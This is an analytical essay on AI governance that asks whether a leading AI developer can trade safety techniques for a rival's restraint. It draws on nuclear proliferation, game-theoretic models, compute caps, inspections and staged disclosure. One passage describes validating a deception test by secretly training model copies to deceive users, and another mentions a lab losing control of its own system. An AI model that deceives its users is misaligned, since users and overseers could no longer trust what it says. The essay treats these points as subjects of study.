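A government can have good reason to make a threat that it would later be foolish to carry out. Governments that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons have faced this problem for decades. They refuse to help countries that want the bomb, hoping to discourage them. If a country builds one anyway, its weapons may have poor locks or untested designs, or its crews may be badly trained. The governments that refused may then want to help make the weapons safer.

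Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, analyse whether the United States should condemn a new nuclear power and hope to persuade it to disarm, attack it, or assist it with safety. They argue that denying countries critical materials makes those that defy the ban more likely to develop unsafe arsenals. Feaver (2014), in *Proliferation theory and nonproliferation practice*, explains that denial also forces them to develop weapons in great secrecy and with minimal testing. Denial can therefore discourage a country from building a bomb but make the bomb more dangerous if the country builds one anyway.

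Another invented example shows how the best choice changes over time. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of building a bomb if it expects safety help afterwards and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The expected harm to the United States is 10 if the country builds the bomb and gets no help, and 6 if it gets help. Before the country decides, refusing help is the better policy because the expected harm is 2 (20% of 10) rather than 3 (50% of 6). Once the country has the bomb, helping reduces the harm from 10 to 6. If the country foresees this, it won't believe a vow to refuse help, so the chance that it builds a bomb is 50% and the expected harm is 3.

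Feaver and Niou argue that the right choice depends partly on whether the country has yet to build a weapon, has built one but not deployed it, is deploying it, or has fully deployed it. The choice also depends on the country's size, its relations with the United States and its tolerance for risk. They also distinguish between purist and pragmatist American preferences on proliferation. A purist government should find it easier to keep a vow never to help, so a pragmatist one has a reason to pretend to be purist.

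They treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a separate case, in which each side tries to influence what the other expects. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy its weapons, whatever kind of government the other has. Each side therefore has a reason to hide how far it would go.

China is a much larger rival with nuclear weapons, so the United States has fewer options. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing apparently harmless AI work, although they think the fear of a decisive disadvantage could change that. They also doubt that cyberattacks alone could eliminate a rival's programme. If the United States will not attack, it has to choose between condemning a dangerous Chinese system, which would leave the danger in place, and helping to make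 it safer.

*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), a theory of deals to stop nuclear programmes, similarly concludes that a deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. Deals are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The threat of immediate conflict can enforce a late deal. An AI leader offering safety knowledge has no comparable threat at a late stage, because by then it would probably share the knowledge even if the deal failed.

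The order of events matters in AI development too, although the stages are less distinct than the nuclear ones. A company can keep improving a model after releasing it, and there may be no single moment when a rival becomes "armed". Before a rival trains a dangerous model, the leader can offer a technique in exchange for a limit on training. Once the model exists, that limit is too late to affect it, and the leader has more reason to share the technique whatever the rival does. The leader can still ask the rival to test the model before release or to keep it away from weapons, but after widespread deployment there is little left to bargain for except the safety of later models.

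## A model in which sharing deters a race

A threat to withhold safety knowledge is weak because carrying it out also endangers the leader. A deal might hold up better if the leader offered general AI knowledge and the rival remained able to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to study such a deal, in which a leader gives a trailing rival some of its discoveries and the rival stops pursuing the most powerful AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because Stafford and Trager see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. They describe their text as preliminary. The Centre for the Governance of AI's list of papers, *International institutions and agreements*, includes it as a July 2022 journal article but doesn't name the journal.

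### How the game works

Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research has a fixed chance of adding one unit, so a trailing rival can catch up by luck. A state's research can include the work of its companies if the state controls who gets the results.

Research can also cause a failure, such as an accident with a newly deployed system. A failure harms both states equally, whoever caused it.

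Each unit of knowledge yields a fixed benefit in every later period. The states split the benefit equally if they both have the unit, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of a unit that only it has. The leader therefore loses half of a unit's benefit by sharing it.

Any discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows in advance how much knowledge this will take. In every period after the breakthrough, the state that reached it first receives a prize and the other incurs a penalty, and neither makes any further decisions.

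At the end of each period, each state sees what the other has discovered and whether anything has failed. The leader then decides how much to share, from nothing to its entire lead. Shared units carry no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried them.

### The deal and the punishment

Under the deal, the rival does no research, and the leader shares one older unit each time it makes a discovery other than transformative AI itself. For example, if the leader is two units ahead and discovers another, it shares the oldest unit that the rival lacks, and its lead returns to two.

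If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the rival does any research, the deal ends for good and both states go back to racing. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The threat is believable in the model because once each state expects the other to race, neither gains by acting differently.

The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The rival gives up its chance of winning, but its knowledge keeps growing and it pays nothing for research. Both states also suffer fewer failures, since only one of them is trying out new technology.

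### Why the size of the lead matters

Stafford and Trager work through a case in which each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery and brings each state an expected loss of 0.25 from failures. Each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, the prize is 1 per period and the penalty for losing is 4. A benefit in the next period counts for 95% of the same benefit now.

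In the model, the deal holds only if the rival is exactly two units behind. These settings give the values below, in periods of research cost. The values exclude the benefits of knowledge the states would already have under the deal.

| Lead | Rival keeps the deal | Rival races | Leader shares | Leader withholds and races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 33.9 | Rival breaks the deal |
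| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 37.2 | 36.3 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 37.2 | 37.7 | Leader breaks the deal |

The rival gets the same stream of knowledge from the deal however far behind it is, but its chance of winning a race falls as the gap grows. It would win about 35% of races from one unit behind and 24% from two. At one unit, the chance is high enough that the rival would rather race than take the deal.

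The leader has the opposite problem. Sharing a unit lowers its payoff by 0.45 per period forever, a loss with a present value of 9. In return, it avoids the rival's failures and the risk of losing a race. But if it is three units ahead and doesn't share its next discovery, it already has about an 88% chance of winning a race, so the extra certainty isn't worth the loss. Even when it is only two units ahead, it just slightly prefers to share.

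Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When the deal holds, it cuts the expected number of failures before transformative AI by almost half, compared with a race from the same position.

The lead in the model is a number of discoveries, and nobody knows how to measure the American lead over China that way. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date, or that the two sides could agree on milestones and a schedule for disclosing them. Negotiators could write either into an agreement, but they still wouldn't know whether the lead was the right size for a deal.

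### Why higher stakes can help

If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every lead. Both sides now have less to fear from losing. The rival would therefore accept the deal even from one unit behind, but the leader no longer gains enough from the rival's restraint to justify sharing. At a lead of one, withholding is now worth 38.4 to the leader, while sharing is still worth 37.2.

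A rival that is far enough behind would always take the deal, because its chance of winning is too small to make racing worthwhile. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share at larger leads, and once they are high enough, there are leads at which both states would accept. Such a deal also requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them is transformative AI, and a moderate benefit from ordinary AI knowledge. If that benefit is too high, both states race whatever the lead.

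Other models of AI races usually reach the opposite conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. The two results are compatible because developers in the earlier model choose only once and can't punish each other later. A bigger prize makes an unregulated race worse and so makes a deal to avoid it more valuable, but this helps only if the two sides can make the deal.

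### When the rival is far behind

Stafford and Trager call it the Hopeless Laggard effect when a large enough lead prevents a race. They show that this effect holds only if the benefit of each unit of ordinary AI knowledge is below a certain threshold.

A distant rival may give up by itself. It has almost no chance of reaching transformative AI first, so it does research only if ordinary discoveries pay for it. With the settings above, a period of research costs the rival 1.25, including failures, and has a 40% chance of earning it half a unit's benefit for ever. That isn't worthwhile if a unit pays less than about 0.33 per period.

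If the benefit of a unit, α, is more than that, the rival keeps researching unless the leader shares to get it to stop. A leader that is far ahead compares two amounts. Withholding keeps one extra unit to itself, which is worth α/2 per period. But the rival then does research, and its failures do the leader an expected λφ of harm per period, where φ is the chance of a failure and λ is the damage. The leader therefore shares if λφ is at least α/2. Since λφ is 0.25 here, it shares if α is no more than 0.5.

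In the worked case, a unit yields 0.9, so a distant rival races and the leader lets it. If a unit yields between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader pays the rival to stay out of the race. The rival has almost no chance of winning, and the leader pays only because it fears the rival will cause an accident. This is the closest the original model comes to the motive for sharing an alignment advance.

### Why knowledge can work where money fails

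A leader could offer money instead. A single large payment fails because no court can enforce the deal, so the rival can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments avoid that problem, but while they continue, the leader keeps making discoveries and the rival doesn't. The leader's advantage grows, and it has less and less reason to pay.

Eventually, the rival may be so far behind that it wouldn't race even if the payments stopped, so the leader would stop them. The rival can foresee this and plans to start racing earlier, while it still has a chance. As with threats to withhold a known series of techniques, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier stage in turn, so the states never make the deal.

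Sharing knowledge avoids this because the lead stays the same. In the tenth year, as in the first, the leader has to keep its promise because the rival could still give it a real race. *The IAEA Solution* presents this as the main advantage of sharing technology over paying a rival.

Cash payments can also work. If discoveries are rare, the payments would last so long that the rival would have little reason to worry about them ending, and for some parameter values only a cash deal works. Sharing knowledge works better than paying when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

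Stafford and Trager also mention letting the rival use the leader's AI over the internet without learning how it works. They didn't model this option, but it would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the rival would fall further behind in research. Proposals to compensate China with finished AI models have this problem too.

### When one side can hide what it is doing

The basic model assumes that both states see everything. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two versions of the game. In each, one side cannot monitor the other at all.

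In the version with hidden research, the rival can accept the leader's knowledge while secretly working on its own. Openly using its secret discoveries would reveal the cheating, as would a failure. For some parameter values the rival would cheat, so the leader never agrees to the deal. For others the deal holds without inspections, for instance if transformative AI is far off or failures are likely or damaging. Even a rival that could never be caught might not cheat, because it would have to fund its own research when it already gets the leader's discoveries for free.

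They also suggest that a little cheating could help, since a rival that can keep some research going has less to lose by joining. Large-scale cheating would need staff and equipment that are hard to hide. This is more plausible for a national programme to overtake the leader than for a small team looking for a more efficient training method.

In the version with hidden discoveries, the rival can't tell whether the leader has found anything, so the leader promises to share one unit every fixed number of periods. If that number were three (an invented figure) and the leader had a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, it would find nothing in about 22% of the three-period intervals and would have to share from its existing lead. After enough bad luck, it would have nothing left to share, and the rival couldn't distinguish that from cheating. Good luck could also end the deal, by making the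 lead so large that the leader no longer wanted to share.

Such a deal can still be an equilibrium if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their benefits are moderate, and each is unlikely to be transformative AI. But Stafford and Trager don't test what happens when both sides can hide their work, which is the more realistic case for the United States and China.

A newer model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives more reason to worry about secrecy. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own rate. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of disaster. When firms can hide progress until they deploy it, a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its competitor can respond, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

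### Can a safety technique replace general AI knowledge?

Stafford and Trager don't model investment in safety. They only mention in a footnote that a deal which stops one state from competing would also reduce the pressure to cut corners. With one change, the worked case can include an alignment advance. Suppose the leader has a technique that makes research safer. Without it, failures in the rival's research cause each state an expected loss of 0.5 per period, and with it the loss falls to 0.25 (both figures are invented for this example). The leader's own research still causes each state an expected loss of 0.25.

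The technique is worthless to the rival if the leader doesn't also share general knowledge. A rival that has stopped doing research causes no failures, so it has nothing to make safer. Such a deal would be worth about −37 to the rival, while racing without the technique would never be worth less than about −16, so the rival would refuse at any distance.

The rival would have more reason to accept the trade if it could keep running AI systems that the technique made safer. Stafford and Trager allow for this, saying that a real agreement might permit research in related areas. A safety technique is better traded for a limit on the size of new training runs than for a complete halt, because a limit leaves the rival with systems that need the technique. The rival might also accept if the technique made its AI more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

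Capability spillover also affects how credible the leader's promise is. A pure safety technique doesn't bring the rival closer to transformative AI, so the leader's lead would grow during the deal, as it does when the leader pays in cash. The rival would gradually lose its power to punish a leader that stopped sharing. The leader might keep sharing because it feared the rival's accidents, but then it would have the same reason to share with a rival that had promised nothing.

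### Taking the technique away

The leader could instead share general knowledge as in the original deal and add the safety technique as an extra, which it would withhold in a race. If both sides were sure that the leader would withhold it, the deal would hold at every lead of two or more, instead of only at two. The rival's research would then lower the leader's payoff by 0.5 per period, more than the 0.45 the leader gains by keeping a unit to itself, so the leader would keep its side of the deal however far ahead it was.

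But once a race had started, the leader would reduce its own expected losses by about 2.8 if it gave the rival the technique. Unless sharing also caused it a larger loss, its threat to withhold the technique wouldn't be believable, and the deal would again hold only at a lead of exactly two.

The threat would have worked mainly by deterring the leader. In the model, the rival already wants the deal at a lead of three or more, and the leader is the one that breaks it. A law barring the leader from helping a racing rival would give the leader a stronger reason to keep sharing its general knowledge. It would also make the race more dangerous if the deal collapsed for another reason, such as a false accusation of cheating.

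Stafford and Trager see a similar problem for governments and other organisations that want to make a race safer, which may be unable to threaten convincingly to do something dangerous. They suggest that when there are several competitors, such an organisation could offer to help whichever one is safest. A competitor that cut corners would then risk strengthening a more careful one. This offer is more credible than a threat to withhold help, because carrying it out means giving help. But it needs at least two rivals that could use the help, and it could leave the most reckless one without the technique.

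### When shared knowledge is risky too

The original model also assumes that the rival never causes a failure by using what the leader shares. That is plausible for a design the leader has already tested and the rival copies exactly. But an alignment technique may work on the leader's models and fail on the rival's, or it may lead to risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* deals with risk compensation, but the states in its model don't trade knowledge for restraint.

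The worked deal holds only if this risk is small. A state that does its own research loses an expected 0.625 to failures for each discovery it makes. The leader would stop sharing, even at a lead of two, if the rival's use of each shared unit caused each state an expected loss of more than about 0.17, just over a quarter of that amount.

Transformative AI is also safe in the model, at least for the winner, who always receives a prize. The leader keeps researching throughout the deal and cannot choose to work more slowly and carefully. If the main danger is that the most advanced developer loses control of its own system, stopping the rival does little to reduce that danger unless the leader uses the time to slow down.

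The model also includes only the two states' gains and losses. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that for the most dangerous technologies, humanity might be better off with a complete ban than a deal that lets the leader continue. For other technologies, people elsewhere might lose more from slower progress than they gain from fewer accidents.

### When racing is too dangerous to be a punishment

In Stafford and Trager's model, failures are damaging, but both states survive them. If a race could end in a catastrophe that destroys everything either side values, a state might not want to restart it even after the other had cheated.

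*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research. Each monitors the other, and a country that catches the other cheating in time can start developing again. In the main example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, and restarting is worthwhile. If that chance is above about 53% and Gan's other figures are unchanged, restarting is no longer worthwhile.

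Gan also considers a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. For roughly the first six months of the pause, the leader would rather stay paused than race in response to cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the rival. After that, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the leader's threat to race believable. An alignment advance can therefore strengthen the threat to race, although it weakens the threat to withhold the advance.

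Safety research can also make the pause last longer. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a cheating rival needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's example, the rival needs 12 months at the start. After 18.9 months, it needs less than 6.9 months, and the pause is no longer sustainable. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by 32%. Gan applies that reduction to the 10% risk assumed in the game. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring, so the pause is sustainable for 25.5 months.

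This result depends on the extra safety disappearing when somebody cheats. Gan assumes that the rival then goes back to its own, weaker safety programme, but a rival that has learnt a technique can keep using it. If the same 32% reduction applied to cheating and racing as well, the countries would need about 12.6 months of warning, but they have only 12 at the start, so the pause could never begin. In this example, giving both countries lasting safety knowledge would lead them to race instead of pause, raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 27%.

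In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress benefits both firms whatever they do, yet it makes restraint easier to sustain. A firm that holds back can still develop AI as fast as safety research allows, so it gives up less profit when that research is faster. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. The model fixes the rate of safety progress, so the firms can't trade safety knowledge.

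A leader that wants a rival to show restraint should therefore look for techniques that let the rival do more with the AI it already has. A technique that mainly makes a race safer gives the rival less reason to avoid racing.

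## Exchanging knowledge for compute limits, inspections or disclosure

A leader and a rival that both want to trade an alignment advance for restraint still have to decide who delivers first. The leader can't take knowledge back once the rival has learnt it, so if it hands over a training method in January in return for a three-year cap on computing power, the rival can drop the cap in February and keep the method. If the rival limits itself first, the leader could then refuse to deliver or hand over something useless, and the rival can't get back a year in which it trained no large models.

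The rival also can't judge what a technique is worth until it has seen it, and after that it no longer needs to give anything in return. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in a 1962 essay on invention, and economists now call it Arrow's information paradox. Suppose an American laboratory offers China a way to stop models from lying in exchange for a cap on compute. Chinese officials will want to know that the method works before they agree. A one-page summary might be enough for their researchers to reproduce it, but without one the officials would have to take a competitor's word. An inventor who sells to a company can rely on patents, but no court can make a government give something in return for an idea it has already used.

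### Showing that a technique works without giving it away

The leader can demonstrate its results while keeping the method secret. Suppose it has a test for deception that the rival wants to check. The rival could prepare twenty copies of an open-weight model and secretly train ten of them to deceive their users. The leader then runs its test and names the ten. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 184,756, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the test detects this kind of deception. It is weaker evidence that the test detects deception that nobody trained into a model on purpose, which may look different.

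A training method is harder to demonstrate. The rival could send a faulty model and get a repaired one back, but it wouldn't send its best model to a competitor, and a method that repairs a small model may fail on a large one. The rival's researchers also learn from a successful demonstration that a solution exists, so they can search for it with more confidence.

A neutral evaluator could test the technique on the rival's real models and tell each side only the score. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would set up an organisation able to do this, the Coalition Technical Body. Its staff would test AI models at the organisation's own facilities or in monitored data centres. They could give governments a summary of the results, but no government would get access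 to another's models. They would also read the code for medium-sized training runs on site, under rules against copying. In a trade, such a body could also hold the technique and release it once the rival had met the terms, so that the leader couldn't back out.

Evaluators can remember what they see. The AI Futures Project has estimated that about 47% of progress in training methods would leak from secure research sites if researchers could go home, and about 14% if nobody could leave or send messages out. It describes these figures as very rough guesses and says its members aren't security experts. Some leakage is plausible, though, because a person can memorise an algorithm, but not the weights of a large model.

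If both sides have knowledge to offer, they can disclose it at the same time. Each first publishes a digital fingerprint of its report, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing one word would change the fingerprint, so neither side can rewrite its report unnoticed after reading the other's. A third party then releases both reports together. The fingerprint proves that a report hasn't changed, but not that it is true or complete. A trailing rival may have little worth disclosing.

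### Paying in instalments

None of these methods stops the rival from dropping its cap after it has the technique. The leader can reduce that risk by releasing its knowledge in parts, each only after the rival has kept its promise for a period such as three months. Donors have paid for nuclear reactor upgrades in stages for a similar reason.

The rival keeps its promise if the gain from cheating is no more than the present value of the tranches it would lose. Suppose each tranche is worth v to the rival, and a benefit one period from now is worth a fraction δ of the same benefit today. If the tranches continue indefinitely, those still to come are worth

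δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

If v is 2 and δ is 0.9 (invented figures, like the others in this example), this is 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.458 and so on, which totals 18. The rival therefore keeps its promise as long as cheating would gain it no more than 18.

That gain includes what the rival gets from dropping its restraint. If restraint lowers the rival's payoff by 1 in every period, starting now, dropping it is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. The deal can then hold as long as any further one-off gain from cheating, such as the profit from a secretly trained model, is at most 8. Without such a gain, the rival will accept restraint that lowers its payoff by up to δv, or 1.8, per period.

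The calculation assumes that the leader notices cheating at once and ends the deal for good, as in Stafford and Trager's model. If the leader delivers four more tranches before noticing, the rival loses only the later ones, which are worth 18 × 0.9⁴, or about 11.8. If the leader delivers twelve, the rival loses about 5.1. Political uncertainty also reduces what the rival would lose by cheating. If the deal has a 20% chance of collapsing in each period for an unrelated reason, such as a change of president, δ effectively falls to 0.72 and the future tranches are again worth only about 5.1.

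The whole deal can collapse if both sides know which tranche will be the last, much as a threat to withhold fails when both sides know which technique will be the last. Suppose there will be ten tranches. If the rival gets the tenth before it has finished its restraint, it can stop without losing any further tranches. If it has to finish first, the leader may then keep the tranche, or may fear the rival's accidents so much that it would have shared the tranche anyway. Either way, the rival has no reason to earn the tenth tranche, and the same is then true of the ninth and all the earlier ones.

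A neutral evaluator that held the last tranche could prevent the leader from withholding it, but not stop a frightened leader from giving it away early. Leaving the number of tranches open is better, and this is easier when the leader is sharing a continuing supply of new tests than when it is sharing a training method with four essential parts.

### Limits on computing power

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

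Governments would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a registered facility. Inspectors there could measure power use. They could also install network cables too slow for training, which needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, or rerun some of the operator's declared work and check that the results matched.

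A country could cheat by doing forbidden training at a registered site or by hiding chips elsewhere. A larger hidden cluster can break the limit sooner but is easier to find. The table compares the time a cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with the date by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of that size.

| Cluster size, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
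|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this schedule, the authorities would register most clusters at about the time those clusters could first break the limit. (The treaty text is stricter and gives countries 120 days to register even the smallest.) But the schedule depends on each government honestly searching for its own chips. If a government wanted to cheat, foreign agencies would rely more on satellite images, electricity use, sales records and informers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so even an honest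 Chinese government might struggle to complete its register.

These figures suggest that a leader sharing knowledge in installments would notice a large violation within days, but could go on sharing for months while the rival ran a small hidden cluster. The leader would therefore have to make the future installments worth more to the rival than what it could gain in those months.

The cap could also prevent the rival from using the technique it received in return. Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes place after a model's main training, and the draft treaty bans such additional training above 10²³ FLOP. Medium-sized runs may use only methods on an approved list. The draft treaty also bars countries from sharing banned research, which could include training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable. Sharing an alignment advance that also greatly improved capabilities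 could therefore be illegal. The draft treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, so a test for deception would cause fewer problems. Negotiators would have to settle whether a training method was legal before the rival accepted the cap.

### Inspections

If a rival promises to admit inspectors and then turns them away, the leader knows immediately, but it is harder to know what the rival did before letting them in. Under the draft treaty, a suspected country must give inspectors access within 24 hours of an order. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These measures should work fairly well for racks of chips, which are heavy and hard to remove unseen, but an engineer could delete the records of a training run in minutes without leaving the building.

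Permanent inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would be better at catching forbidden software. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the inspectors rerun a random 5% of the declared computing jobs and the rival has hidden forbidden training in 20 of them. The inspectors would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of rerunning at least one of the 20. If the rival needed 60 jobs, the chance would be about 95%, so large projects are again easier to catch than small ones.

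A serious weakness of the draft treaty is that either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. Such inspections require consensus on the treaty's Executive Council, which initially consists of those two countries. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and would face at most 20 surprise inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. Each country would keep its own intelligence operation as a second check. A leader sharing its alignment advances in stages could add a simpler rule, that refusing an inspection cancels the next stage. The rival would keep its veto, but using it would mean losing access to further advances.

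Inspections also reveal the rival's own secrets, and the leader's too if the access is mutual. The AI Futures Project has considered four ways to handle this, and all except a shutdown are compatible with Plan A:

- *Total research transparency*: companies make nearly all their research public immediately, including algorithms and code, but keep model weights and some data secret.
- *Filtered transparency*: American and Chinese auditors work inside the research sites, and the public sees only reports that both sides have approved.
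- *Algorithmic security*: researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send information out, although finished models can go to the data centres that serve customers.
- *Shutdown*: governments ban large-scale AI research, so there are no new methods to inspect or protect.

The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency, mainly because outside experts could then check the companies' safety claims and help governments regulate well. To protect model weights, the project would limit the data leaving research sites to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy, but a one-megabyte description of a training method would take a second.

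Total research transparency would end conditional sharing. The leader's alignment advances would become public almost as soon as its researchers found them, so it would have nothing to withhold if the rival cheated. Filtered transparency suits the bargain better. Auditors could check the rival's compute limit while the leader kept its next technique secret, though an auditor or researcher could leak it. Algorithmic security would protect techniques for longer, but everyone outside would have to trust a small group of auditors whose work they couldn't check.

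### Disclosure

Unlike with a compute limit, neither side can take back information it has shared. If the rival stops disclosing, the leader keeps what it has already learnt. This makes disclosure easier to exchange simultaneously for an alignment advance than compute limits or inspections.

Scher and colleagues propose early stages before a full treaty, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. Each country would also notify the other before its largest training runs, but could keep its weights and algorithms secret. A leading country that wanted safety information in return for an alignment technique would have to ask for more, such as failed tests and descriptions of accidents.

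The leader can check some of what its rival reports. If a Chinese company reports that its open-weight model refuses 95% of dangerous requests (an invented figure), an American laboratory can download the model and repeat the test. It can't do that with a model the company uses only internally. Accidents that cross a border are easier to check because the victim may report them too.

Cheating is hard to notice because it usually consists of staying silent, and a company that is hiding accidents reports nothing, just like one that has had none. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, but a company might still keep a secret for years. A company can also keep its promise to disclose problems by never looking for them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that full openness might discourage companies from studying misbehaviour that would make them look bad.

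Requiring the rival to run particular tests on every major model and report the scores is better than asking for whatever it happens to find. Even then, the leader may never learn that a report was incomplete, so it should exchange knowledge it could accept giving away for nothing, such as its own test results.

### How compute growth shortens a deal

A compute limit becomes harder to enforce over time even if both sides keep to it, because chips have uses other than training and their total number keeps growing. Gan's model of a joint pause assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A rival that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7. By then the leader has about half as long to notice and respond, even though it is still as far ahead as before.

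Countries need more monitoring when they have less time to catch a rival cheating. In Gan's main example, a country receives 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if it cheats and is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. With 12 months to catch the rival, monitors need only about a 3% chance of discovering the cheating each month. After two years, they have less time and need about 6.5%, but neither country is willing to pay for more than about 5.4%, so the pause can last only 18.9 months. This level of deterrence is also fairly weak protection, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

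The deal would hold for almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if it cost twice as much. A leader that needed two months to restart its research after discovering cheating could rely on the deal for only 10.9 months. A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, which rules out a deal at the original monitoring cost. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact timings mean little for real negotiations. The conclusion that warning time shrinks is more robust, as long as chips keep accumulating and the rival can divert them to secret research.

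Better algorithms weaken a fixed training limit as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243 during Plan A's five-year pause. A model that needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would fit under the draft's 10²⁴ limit by the end. The draft therefore also bans research into much more efficient training, although a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

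If a leader shared equally valuable batches of findings every year, it would eventually be offering too little, because the rival's temptation to cheat would grow. The leader could instead save more valuable findings for later. The two sides could also limit how many new chips they make each year, as the draft treaty allows.

A leader that trades away techniques that also make AI more capable could help its rival catch up sooner, which would shorten the leader's own warning time. In Gan's main example, about 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and halving the rate at which it spreads would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

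### Setting an exchange rate

Nobody knows how many months of a compute limit a rival should accept in exchange for a test for deception. Expressing both in the same unit, such as months of delay, may help. Suppose a rival won't release a model because the model deceives users, and it expects the fix to take six months. A technique that fixed the problem immediately would save those six months. If a month's delay to its next model would hurt the rival as much as a month's delay to this one, it should be willing to accept a compute cap that delays the next model by four months. But if deception isn't what is delaying the release, the technique saves no time, and the rival may refuse even a one-month delay.

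The leader also has a minimum it will accept in return. Suppose it loses 1.5 from each tranche because the rival becomes a stronger competitor, but gains 0.5 because the rival's accidents become less likely. The leader then needs restraint worth at least 1 to it in each period. In the earlier example, the rival would accept a loss of up to 1.8 from restraint. Any limit that is worth at least 1 to the leader and sets the rival back by no more than 1.8 could therefore work.

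The two sides can value the same limit very differently. The rival might lose 5 from a cap on all training while the leader gains 3, so no tranche of this size could secure it. If the rival instead promised to test only the largest models before release, it might lose 0.5 and the leader might gain 2. Negotiators should look for limits like this before arguing about the size of a general cap.

The leader and its rival could also tie the length of the rival's restraint to measured results. The rival might owe six months of restraint for a technique that halved the rate of dangerous failures in its models, but only one month for a technique that cut the rate by a tenth. The rival would then have a reason to make the technique look ineffective, and the leader would have a reason to choose techniques that worked well on the agreed test but not elsewhere. A neutral evaluator would have to run the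 test and keep the questions secret from both sides.

The two sides would also need to revise the rate often as researchers publish techniques and improve algorithms. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A similar rule could let an evaluator suspend a tranche that had become dangerous to share. For routine changes to the rate, the two sides would need to meet much more often than every three years, the interval between the draft's review conferences.

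### Whether the leader must accept limits too

In the simplest version of the bargain, the rival limits its computing power and the leader gives only knowledge in return. As the leader pulled ahead, the rival would lose its ability to punish a broken promise and have more reason to fear what the leader might do with its AI.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure an adversary that might attack first if it thought American AI would soon threaten its survival. In the paper, "restraint" means an American decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if powerful AI made this easy, not a limit on compute.

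Such a promise is hard to believe, partly because a large financial penalty for breaking it might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Governments also change, and the next president may not keep a promise that this one made sincerely. A leader who broke a public promise would risk embarrassment, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

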